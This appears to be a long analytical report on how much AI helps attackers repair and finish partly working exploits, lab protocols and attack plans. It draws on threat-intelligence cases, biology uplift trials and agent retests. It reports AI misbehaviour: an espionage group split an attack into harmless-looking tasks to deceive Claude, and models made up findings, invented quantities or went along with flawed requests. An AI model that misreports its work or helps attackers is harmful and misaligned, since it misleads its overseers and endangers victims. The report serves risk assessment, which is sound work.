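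The attacker used AI in every phase of the operation, using at least two commercial services to plan attacks, write tools and organise stolen data. AWS judges the attacker's own skill to be low to medium, yet the attacker took over the central account systems of several organisations and targeted their backups, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

The attacker's own notes also record repeated failures. AI had supplied technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. AWS concludes that the attacker could not compile custom exploits or debug failed ones. A custom tool for mapping victims' networks worked for its immediate purpose but failed in unusual cases. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

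This case is good evidence that an attacker can do a lot of damage without being able to repair an exploit. It is weaker evidence about repair, because the failures had different causes. Some targets had already installed the patch, some had closed the necessary connection, and some ran a version of the operating system that didn't have the flaw. Debugging can't make an exploit work on a flaw that isn't there, so an expert would have given up on that exploit too. AWS doesn't count how many attempts failed because of the code and how many because of the target, so nobody can tell from this case how often a fault in AI-written code saved a victim.

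### An AI-written zero-day

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first one that Google's investigators believed criminals had developed with AI. It let attackers who already had a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication, the second login check, in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many victims at once, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw first.

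Google had high confidence that AI was involved because the script had tidy textbook formatting, a great many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google did not think the attackers had used its own model, Gemini.

It is less clear whether the exploit would have succeeded. Google's report says that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) also attributes to Google the finding that errors in the attackers' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use, but the report doesn't say this. It mentions "implementation errors" once, to explain that the flaw in the server tool did not come from common errors of that kind.

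SiliconANGLE may have misread that passage, or someone at Google may have mentioned faults to its reporter. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* repeats that the company's discovery may have stopped the attack, and Cybersecurity Dive attributes the failure to Google's intervention. Both accounts rely on what Google said, though, and Google has an interest in the version that credits its own work.

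If the script had serious errors, an assessor should classify it as a partially working output that an experienced group had not yet managed to finish. If Google simply acted first, the script was a finished exploit. Given the sources, it is safer to classify it as finished and mark its reliability as unknown.

The attackers were experienced. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said they had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*. CyberScoop also reported that Google had yet to determine whether AI also found the flaw, although Google says in its report that it has high confidence that AI supported the discovery. Nobody outside the group knows how much of the script a person corrected, so we can't tell from this case how much skill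 the AI replaced.

### Checking exploits in bulk

The same Google report describes a different approach by APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google judges that this gave the group a stronger collection of exploits than it could practically have built without AI.

A group that can check code in bulk doesn't need every piece to work. VulnCheck rejected more than half of the new entries in the public collection on GitHub. A collection like that wastes a beginner's time, but a group that can sort it with little effort can discard the useless entries and have its skilled people work on the promising ones.

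Google also saw attackers experimenting with AI agents and deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make exploits more reliable before using them. Attackers can fix failed exploits on these systems without alerting anyone. Google doesn't say how many exploits APT45 got working this way or whether it used them against anyone, so the case is evidence of the method but not of how often it works.

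Attackers probably commonly use AI for repairs, too. According to Google, they most often use language models the way everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

### A seller who could not write the product alone

An attacker with little skill can sometimes complete the repairs by relying on the model. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or debugged the essential parts, such as the encryption, without AI.

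The price doesn't prove that the ransomware worked well for buyers, since even the faulty VECT ransomware would have passed a casual demonstration. But the seller got much further with debugging than the firewall attacker did, though both had little skill of their own and relied on commercial models.

Their tasks may explain the difference better than their abilities. A ransomware developer can test the program repeatedly on a spare computer and paste every error message back into the chat. The firewall attacker was working against other people's networks, where a failure might be due to faulty code, a patch or a closed connection, and the model had only the information the attacker thought to provide. The ransomware developer also couldn't switch to an easier target, because a program that doesn't run is hard to keep selling.

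This explanation fits two cases, from investigations that weren't designed to be compared. But it matches the earlier point that a fault is much easier to repair when tests are safe and informative and require few resources.

### Does incomplete code help the middle most?

Partially working code seems likely to be most useful to people with moderate skill, because beginners can't fix it and experts could have written it themselves.

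RAND's trial doesn't support this, since the estimated gain on the easiest chain was larger for novices than for technical participants. But the result is too uncertain to refute the idea, and the trial had no expert group. Participants could also question a chatbot, which is more help than a single broken file.

In Hack The Box's results, the advantage of its AI teams peaked at 3.89 times on medium challenges, compared with 2.40 on very easy ones and 2.97 on hard ones. These results are less favourable than they first look, because they compare levels of task difficulty and the company only assumes that mid-career people work on medium tasks.

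A simple model shows how difficulty and skill can trade places. Suppose the chance of completing an attack is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − *s* − *h*))

where *d* is the difficulty of the task, *s* is the person's skill and *h* is the help from AI. The chance is 50% when skill and help together equal the difficulty, and it flattens out towards 0% and 100% on either side. The invented table gives a novice a skill of 0, a technical person 2 and an expert 4. Each receives the same amount of help, 1.

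| Task | Novice | Technical person | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*d* = 1) | 27% → 50% | 73% → 88% | 95% → 98% |
| Medium (*d* = 3) | 5% → 12% | 27% → 50% | 73% → 88% |
| Hard (*d* = 5) | 1% → 2% | 5% → 12% | 27% → 50% |

On each task, the largest gain is 23 percentage points and goes to the person who falls just short of being able to do it. That is the novice on the easy task, the technical person on the medium one and the expert on the hard one. RAND's results look much like the first two columns, since novices gained more on the easiest chain and almost no one in either tier completed the harder ones. Many other models would also fit so few numbers.

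The assumption that everyone gets equal help is doubtful. A faulty program helps only someone who can notice and fix the fault, so *h* should increase with skill for a partially working output. If the novice gets none of the benefit, nobody in the table gains more than 15 points on the easy task, and that gain goes to the technical person. The novice keeps almost all of the benefit if the program stops with a clear error message, but may lose it if the fault is silent.

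Skill also has more than one dimension. In Tang and colleagues' study, players with intermediate contest expertise were in the middle by one measure, but those with little AI practice did poorly. Anthropic has noticed something similar among real attackers. It gave its maximum risk score to a cyber-espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many hacking techniques as medium-risk groups. They stood out for the software they had built around the model, which let an agent link the stages of an attack.

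So "the middle gains most" is a poor rule for a rating. A more defensible rule is that the largest gain goes to people who can almost do the particular task and can recognise the particular faults. Even this rests mostly on reasoning about how repair works, since none of these studies gave the same faulty output to people at several skill levels.

### Changing the target instead of the code

The firewall attacker is the main evidence that weak attackers switch targets when their code fails. Answer shopping in Tang and colleagues' contest is a milder form of this habit, in which people switched answers instead of targets.

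An attacker who moves on after a failed attempt isn't necessarily unskilled, because trying other targets often takes less time than repairing the exploit. Suppose an automated attempt takes two minutes of an attacker's time and works on one target in 200. Each success then takes an average of 400 minutes, or just under seven hours. If repairing a failed exploit takes 20 hours and works half the time, each working exploit takes an average of 40 hours. A skilled criminal who wants one victim, and doesn't care which, would save time by switching targets.

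If the repaired exploit would then work on 50 victims, repair becomes by far the better choice, because the 40 hours come to 48 minutes per victim. The repair only has to be done once, so it makes most sense for attackers who can reuse the result. The ransomware seller could sell the same program to several customers, and APT45 was building a collection. The JADEPUFFER operator, whose first ransomware discarded its key, came back with a version that stored it.

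An attacker who needs one particular victim can't switch to an easier target. A spy who wants a certain ministry's files has to repair the exploit, find another way in or give up, so a fault the spy can't fix gives the ministry real protection. An attacker scanning the whole internet can skip the systems where the exploit fails, so the same fault mostly affects which victims are hit.

The second hypothesis therefore holds for one well-documented attacker and fails for at least one, the ransomware seller. It also depends on persistence being expensive, which is becoming less true. According to the news report *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while lowering their costs. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new.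 If an agent can keep trying for a few more dollars, a weak attacker has less reason to leave a difficult target alone, so observations of a single attacker in early 2026 may soon be out of date.

### The attacks nobody records

Investigators learned so much about the firewall attacker because the attacker left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. Google recognised the zero-day as AI-assisted partly because the script still contained the comments and an invented severity score. A more careful attacker would have protected the server and cleaned up the script.

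Repair makes this bias worse, because someone who understands AI-written code well enough to fix it may also rewrite it, which removes the signs of AI use that investigators look for. The attackers who are best at finishing partially working code are therefore the least likely to be recorded as using AI.

The distortion could be large. In an invented example, 100 attackers use AI-written code, and 20 of them can repair it. If investigators catch and identify 5% of those 20 and 30% of the other 80, the record will contain 1 attacker who can repair code and 24 who can't. A reader would conclude from the record that 4% of the attackers can repair code, when the true share is 20%.

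Hultquist thinks attackers have probably built far more zero-days with AI than Google has identified, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). He is well placed to judge, but this is a guess, and his employer sells protection against such attacks.

Many failures are also hidden. A person who asks for an exploit, can't get it to run and gives up leaves no victim and no incident report. An AI provider might see the conversation, but only if it took place on that provider's service, and the firewall attacker used at least two providers. Because the numbers of hidden successes and failures are unknown, the recorded attacks can show that a certain kind of person once finished the job, but not how likely the next one is to do so.

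## Draft laboratory protocols and attack plans

The ransomware seller could run a broken program on a spare computer a hundred times in a day. Someone with a faulty laboratory protocol gets far fewer tries, because each run uses up materials and can take days or weeks. A failed run also often looks much the same whichever step was wrong. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the same contrast in legitimate research. AI can generate and score huge numbers of candidate answers in mathematics and program search because checking each one takes almost no time or money, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

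Suppose a harmless culture takes ten days to show whether it worked, and a run fails because one of five steps is wrong. Testing the steps one at a time takes 30 days on average, even if the correction itself takes a minute. A laboratory with enough equipment could test all five in parallel and finish in ten days. But if two steps are wrong, all five tests fail, because correcting either step alone isn't enough.

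Catching errors before the first run is therefore very valuable. Suppose a hypothetical protocol has twelve steps, each 95% likely to be right, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the whole protocol has a 0.95¹² ≈ 54% chance of being right. A reader who corrects half of the errors raises each step to 97.5% and the whole protocol to 74%, while one who corrects 90% of them raises the whole protocol to 94%.

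A reader can also make a protocol worse. If the reader who catches half of the errors also wrongly changes 5% of the correct steps, each step has about a 93% chance of being right and the whole protocol has a 41% chance, which is lower than if that reader had followed the draft exactly as written.

### How much skill the bench demands

Some of what a reader needs is tacit knowledge. This includes expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, which an AI could in principle supply. It also includes physical skill, such as a steady hand.

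*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026), an article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts laboratory skills by how long they take to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with documented fixes | Weeks to months |
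| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that people who rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier are overconfident, because the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Their estimates come from the combined experience of SecureBio's own scientists, about 60 years, not from measurements.

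The argument is strongest when the protocol is correct. A faulty one can require skills from further down the table, because troubleshooting guides don't cover new errors introduced by a model. A beginner who could have followed a good protocol after a month of practice may then need years of experience to diagnose the problem. However, many errors in a draft are ordinary, and a careful person could find some of them by comparing the draft with a textbook.

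### Grading a protocol on paper

Nobody should carry out a dangerous protocol to see whether it works, so assessors mostly grade the text. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes the method that the UK AI Security Institute was using in December 2024. A model is given a high-level goal and writes detailed instructions. A second model then grades them against a rubric, a list of requirements written by experts. The published example is a harmless task, making a petunia resistant to a pesticide.

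The grader gives two scores. The end-to-end score runs from 0 to 10 and estimates how likely the protocol is to succeed exactly as written. To set it, the grader goes through the levels in order and stops at the first one with an unmet requirement. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks an essential component, and one that scores 5 or more counts as feasible. The partial-credit score adds up points for every requirement the answer meets, regardless of its place in the list.

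Pencharz and colleagues explain why they need both an end-to-end score and a score with the missing component added. Two answers may each score 2 out of 10 end to end because they lack the same component. With that component added, one might score 3 and the other 8, so the second needs much less repair work.

The grader's scores were too high. It rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the test, as feasible. When human experts checked a small sample of answers graded feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. A common reason was that the answer called for a generic component where the rubric required a specific one to be named. Pencharz and colleagues wonder whether that requirement matters to success. It probably depends on the reader, since a specialist would easily choose a suitable component, while a beginner might not realise they had to choose one.

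The institute also planned to count "nudges". A critic model with the rubric points out the next missing requirement, the first model tries again, and the score is the number of nudges needed to reach 10 out of 10. This is close to a direct count of the corrections a draft needs. But because the critic already has the answers, the count, like an expert's estimate of repair time, leaves out the work of discovering what is wrong.

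### Counting fatal errors

A protocol can score well on a rubric that adds up points and still contain one error that makes it fail. Developers have begun to count such errors separately in their system cards, the test reports they publish when they release a model. For the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. The rubric was worth 96 points and listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure.

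| Who wrote the protocols | Protocols | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical errors. The differences between models are less certain than they look. Every participant had 16 hours to work, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread those hours over four days and the other two groups over three. This may be why Opus 4.5 appears to beat its successor.

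Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical errors notable, though a draft with 1.8 errors is still some way from a working protocol. If each of the 18 possible errors occurred independently in 10% of drafts, the average would be 1.8, and only 15% of drafts would avoid them all. At the measured average of 4.3, only 0.7% would. A reader who corrected half of the critical errors would raise that 0.7% to about 10%, and one who corrected 90% would raise it to about 65%. These percentages are rough because real errors tend to cluster, but they show how much a draft's value depends on the reader's ability to correct it. Anthropic adds that a large gap remains between a perfect protocol and a successful experiment.

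Automated scores for the same model look far more alarming. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two long written virology tasks. These tasks and rubrics differed from those used to count critical errors, so the scores don't contradict that count. But an assessor who saw only the 0.94 would probably guess that very little repair work was left.

Rubrics can also understate a model's ability. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.77 on the first of those tasks, slightly less than its predecessor. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewarded, and did not regard it as a real loss of ability. That is surely right for experts, who fill in routine steps from habit, but a beginner may need the steps that the model left out.

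Neither kind of score measures how easy an error is to notice. Specialists who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry found that it presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up, so the only way to tell was to recalculate them. An invented number in a protocol is a silent fault, and the text around it gives no reason to check. The biology specialists reported that the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and that it recovered poorly when someone pointed out its mistakes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model still had several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier Mythos model below the company's higher biological threshold.

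Experts can miss errors too. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might partly be because people don't recognise mistakes outside their own field.

One exercise with Mythos 5 suggests that AI can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three generalist teams scored higher than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams is a very small sample, and the graders assessed only the plans, which were not tested on plants. All six biologists also had PhDs, so the result applies more to trained scientists working outside their speciality than to beginners.

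### Tests of troubleshooting

Some benchmarks test troubleshooting instead of protocol writing. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work, with images. Experts average 22% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. For each question, the model has to pick out all the true statements from a list, but someone troubleshooting a real experiment has no list that includes the cause.

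*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gets closer to that situation. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. For each decision, an agent sees everything the researchers knew at the time and has to commit to the next step, which the test compares with what the laboratory decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it.

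This matters for repair because finding a fault in a protocol mostly means choosing the next test. If one sentence from a person is enough to redirect the agent, a person with good judgement and little time could contribute a lot. The 41% may understate how well the agent chose, since a different experiment from the laboratory's might have been just as good. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from one run of each of 20 tasks.

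OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks on reading raw results. OpenAI notes that everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss. Raw results are more relevant here than published figures because someone repairing a protocol sees mostly failed experiments.

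None of these tests measures both numbers used in the calculation for the twelve-step protocol, which are how many errors a person or model corrects and how many correct steps they spoil. An assessor could measure both by planting known errors in a harmless protocol and counting the changes of each kind.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about beginners comes from a trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that used harmless materials to model the steps of producing a virus. They received goals but no protocols, and could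 try each task as often as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%).

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

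The intermediate results favour AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. A model pooling all the tasks estimated an average gain of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

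AI seems to have helped novices get further without helping more of them finish. This resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's hacking trial, though the laboratory trial measured progress much more closely. The steps that people completed may still matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks. But the 22-step analysis was one of several exploratory analyses, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

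The AI group fell behind on only one step, the end of the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right materials from a list. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner but was no quicker to submit correct ones, because the models often gave wrong answers. Novices could not easily tell which answers were wrong, so the errors went unnoticed until something failed in the laboratory.

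Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how to keep a sample free of contamination, which is hard to convey in text. Participants with AI became less confident between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

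### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The trial's low completion rates looked like evidence for the tacit knowledge barrier. In the cloning task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials. By the trial's count, 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggests that most failed because of their technique.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, changes this picture. It draws on the participants' notebooks, which show that many people requested both correct and incorrect materials, then used the incorrect ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

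| | People with a workable plan | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Reanalysis | 29 | 12 | 41% |

So the hands-on work was perhaps half the obstacle it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because the people who chose badly might also have failed at the lab work. Those with a workable plan were probably more capable to begin with.

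The reanalysis also changes our understanding of what kind of repair the novices needed. Choosing the materials required only computation, so someone who knew how could have checked the plan before starting laboratory work. Instead, thirty-one people went into the laboratory with a plan that could not work. An assessor should therefore record whether a fault in a protocol can be found on paper, because a better model or a second opinion can remove that kind of fault without anyone gaining manual skill.

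Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and that they handle badly written questions much better. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That calculation is generous, and the later tasks would still have been obstacles, but it is a good reason not to use the 5.2% as an estimate for current models. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading their results as a worst case.

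### Four times as accurate on a computer

Novices did far better with AI when the work stayed on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results for comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had no AI. (The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.)

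The age of the models can't explain the difference between the two studies, because both used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Manual difficulty alone can't explain the laboratory result either. Suppose 10% of novices can work out the right procedure without AI and 40% can with it, and that a quarter of those who know the procedure can carry it out. Then 2.5% succeed without AI and 10% with it. Manual difficulty cuts both rates to a quarter, but the ratio between them is still four. In the laboratory the ratio was about 0.8, and the top of its confidence interval was well below four.

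The advantage in knowledge itself must therefore have shrunk. One likely cause, according to the reanalysis, is that the models gave wrong answers on the questions that mattered. Another may be time. With eight weeks and unlimited attempts, the internet group could learn from videos and its own failures, and so catch up on what the AI group heard on the first day. People answering a question on a screen don't get that chance. The example also assumes that AI doesn't affect manual skill, but a beginner who trusts wrong advice may practise the wrong thing.

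On the computer tasks, models working alone frequently scored higher than novices who had the same models to help them, so some people must have made the results worse by ignoring good answers or asking poor questions. In laboratory work, the model can't take over, because somebody has to do the experiment, look at the result and describe it well enough for the model to help. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

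The computer study is better evidence of whether AI can help a novice improve a plan, and the laboratory trial is better evidence of whether the novice can get a result from it. Neither measures repair directly, because neither gave all participants the same faulty protocol to fix.

### When the AI repairs a person's plan

In all these cases the AI supplies the draft and a person makes it work. An attacker can also do the reverse, by writing a plan and asking the AI to improve it. Amazon measured both in a study published in July 2026. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with a little relevant education write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. There were three groups:

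| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Revised it with AI |
| Control | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Did not take part |
| Treatment | Wrote a plan with AI | Did not take part |

Gupta and colleagues compared the treatment group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans to measure *generative* uplift, their term for the benefit of AI when someone starts from nothing. They compared the crossover group's plans before and after revision to measure *revisionist* uplift. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. An effect counted as material only if the same measure improved in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale.

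The model stayed below the threshold overall, with only radiological plans slightly above it. Amazon therefore changed the model's training and filters, and the model did not exceed the threshold when the test was repeated.

In at least one of the four fields, the two ways of using AI had statistically significant but opposite effects, with one improving plans and the other making them worse. For chemical plans, the experts found no gain in the science, but revision with AI improved the practical organisation. A study that made only one of the two comparisons would have missed these differences.

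The requirement to pass both comparisons protects against false alarms but could miss a real danger, because an attacker needs only one effective way to use a model. If AI helped a great deal with revision but not at all with writing from scratch, evaluators applying the rule would find no material uplift.

Experts graded each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded. This helps show where a plan is weak, since an early mistake doesn't hide good work later on. But stage grades, like partial credit, can make a plan look better than it is, so the experts also judged each plan as a whole.

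When a person writes a partially working draft and the AI revises it, the repair depends on the model's ability to find fault with the draft. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are weak at this. Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated a user's unworkable idea without questioning it, and Mythos 5 often noticed a scientific flaw in a request but went ahead anyway. Such a model is likely to help someone whose plan is basically sound but has gaps, though it may make a plan that rests on a mistake longer and more convincing without correcting the mistake.

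An important weakness of Amazon's measure of revision is that the crossover group had four more hours to work on its plans, and no group spent those hours revising without AI. Some of any improvement may have come from the extra time or a night's sleep. Adding a fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would show how much of the repair came from the model.

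## Agents that debug and deploy their own output

An agent that can run the program it writes sees the result, so it can correct mistakes that it would have missed by rereading. It repeats this cycle until the program works or the budget runs out, doing much of the repair work that a chatbot leaves to its user. A model that revises a laboratory plan has only the text to work from. This difference partly explains why AI has advanced faster in hacking than in biology. As CSIS points out, hacking takes place entirely online, and AI training favours skills that are easy to check.

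### What the loop repairs

Suppose an agent, instead of a chatbot, writes the archive's photograph program. The first run stops at the missing library, and the agent installs it. The second stops at the missing folder, and the agent searches the disk for the right one. The agent discovers the memory problem only if it tests the program on thousands of photographs, because a test with ten doesn't crash. The check that compares file names never produces an error, so the agent has no reason to look at it. The password isn't on the computer, so a person has to supply it.

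The loop therefore removes faults that show up in a test the agent can feasibly repeat. To find the faulty check, the agent would need a test that should fail, such as damaging one copy on purpose to see whether the program reports the damage. An agent may think of this unprompted, but someone who knows the job can ask for it.

A hypothetical example shows how much error messages matter. A program has eight faults, and each attempt to fix one has a 50% chance of working. With one attempt per fault, the chance of fixing all eight is 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%. If every fault produces an error message, the agent knows when a fix has failed and can try again. With up to five attempts per fault, the chance rises to (1 − 0.5⁵)⁸ ≈ 78%. If two of the eight faults produce no error message and get only one attempt each, the chance drops to about 21%. Even 21% is an overestimate if the agent doesn't try to fix faults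 it hasn't noticed.

Agents can also fail at running the debug-and-deploy loop. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end to end cyberattacks without humans*, the International AI Safety Report in early 2026 described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of an operation's state and could not recover from simple errors without human help. Later tests suggest that the strongest models have largely overcome these problems, at least on simulated networks.

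### RAND's challenges, eight months on

In RAND's human trial, people using 2025 chatbots almost never completed the harder hacking challenges within eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding-agent software, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge.

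The agent needed help only with processes that hung, meaning they stopped responding without ending. Hangs are hard for the agent's loop to handle because they produce neither a result nor an error message to act on. A person can fix a hang without understanding the attack, just by noticing that nothing has happened for a while.

The retest changed both the model and the way of using it:

| | 2025 models | 2026 models |
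|---|---|---|
| A person applies a chatbot's answers | Harder challenges almost never completed | Not tested |
| An agent runs its own commands | Not tested | Every challenge solved |

Without the two missing combinations, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the loop. Other evidence suggests that both changes mattered. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the simple agent software in its tests lowers success rates, so the results understate what models could do with better software. Newer models also get much further than older ones on the institute's network tests with the same budget.

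The retest also involved different people. The trial's participants were new to the challenges, while the researchers who did the retest knew that the challenges had solutions. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, given how little the researchers contributed, but they didn't test it on new novices.

The missing combinations matter most to someone choosing safeguards. If the loop made most of the difference, restricting chatbots would achieve little while agent software stayed freely available. The combined result is the right estimate of what attackers can do today, because they can get the newer model and the agent software together.

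### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack of this kind, which predates the retest. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

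Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then mostly decided whether to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a target's network, and which data to take.

The report gives working times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the longer human times went with the longer AI times, people accounted for 3–5% of the hours. That is less than the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them, though the two figures may measure different things. The true human share may be larger than either figure, because the examples leave out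 the work of building the attack software and Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service.

The operators also had to check Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. A false claim is a silent fault if the next step relies on it without a test. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

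That obstacle now seems smaller, at least for some attacks. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an agent framework (software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a task) had exploited flaws without human input. Markovic (2026) notes in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that patches already existed for those flaws. The case therefore shows that an agent can attack unpatched systems on its own, which is a much weaker result than getting into up-to-date ones.

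Attackers no longer have to build such a framework themselves, as the espionage group did. According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says attackers have taken over frameworks made for authorised security testing. They combine these with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

### What people still supply

The human jobs are easy to overlook in tests, because whoever designs the test does most of them in advance.

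| Job | In the espionage campaign | In a typical network test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Human operators | The test's designers |
| Getting into the network | AI, after a person approved the attack | Already done when the test begins |
| Repairing failed code and commands | AI | AI |
| Checking whether a result is real | Human operators | The test itself |
| Deciding what to take | Human operators, from the AI's findings | The test's instructions |

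An assessor who reads that an agent "needed no human help" should ask what the agent was given at the start. If it started with access to the network, the assessor has to explain in the threat model how an attacker would get that access. Many attackers could buy or steal it, but it should still be listed as a gap. For example, one AI-written exploit that criminals planned to use on many victims at once worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

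The work left to humans also limits how much an agent can speed up an attack. Suppose an attack takes an expert 20 hours, including two hours of checking results and making decisions. Even if an agent did everything else instantly, the attack would still take two hours, so it could be at most ten times faster. But those two hours can be spread out. At ten minutes of attention for every one to four hours of AI work, one operator could supervise 6 to 24 agents, which helps explain how a single group could pursue about 30 targets.

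The person also needs different skills. Repairing an exploit takes technical knowledge, while choosing a victim takes knowing who has valuable data or might pay a ransom. A criminal who can't program may be good at choosing victims, and would gain more from an agent than a skilled programmer who doesn't know whom to attack.

### Half the steps and none of the attacks

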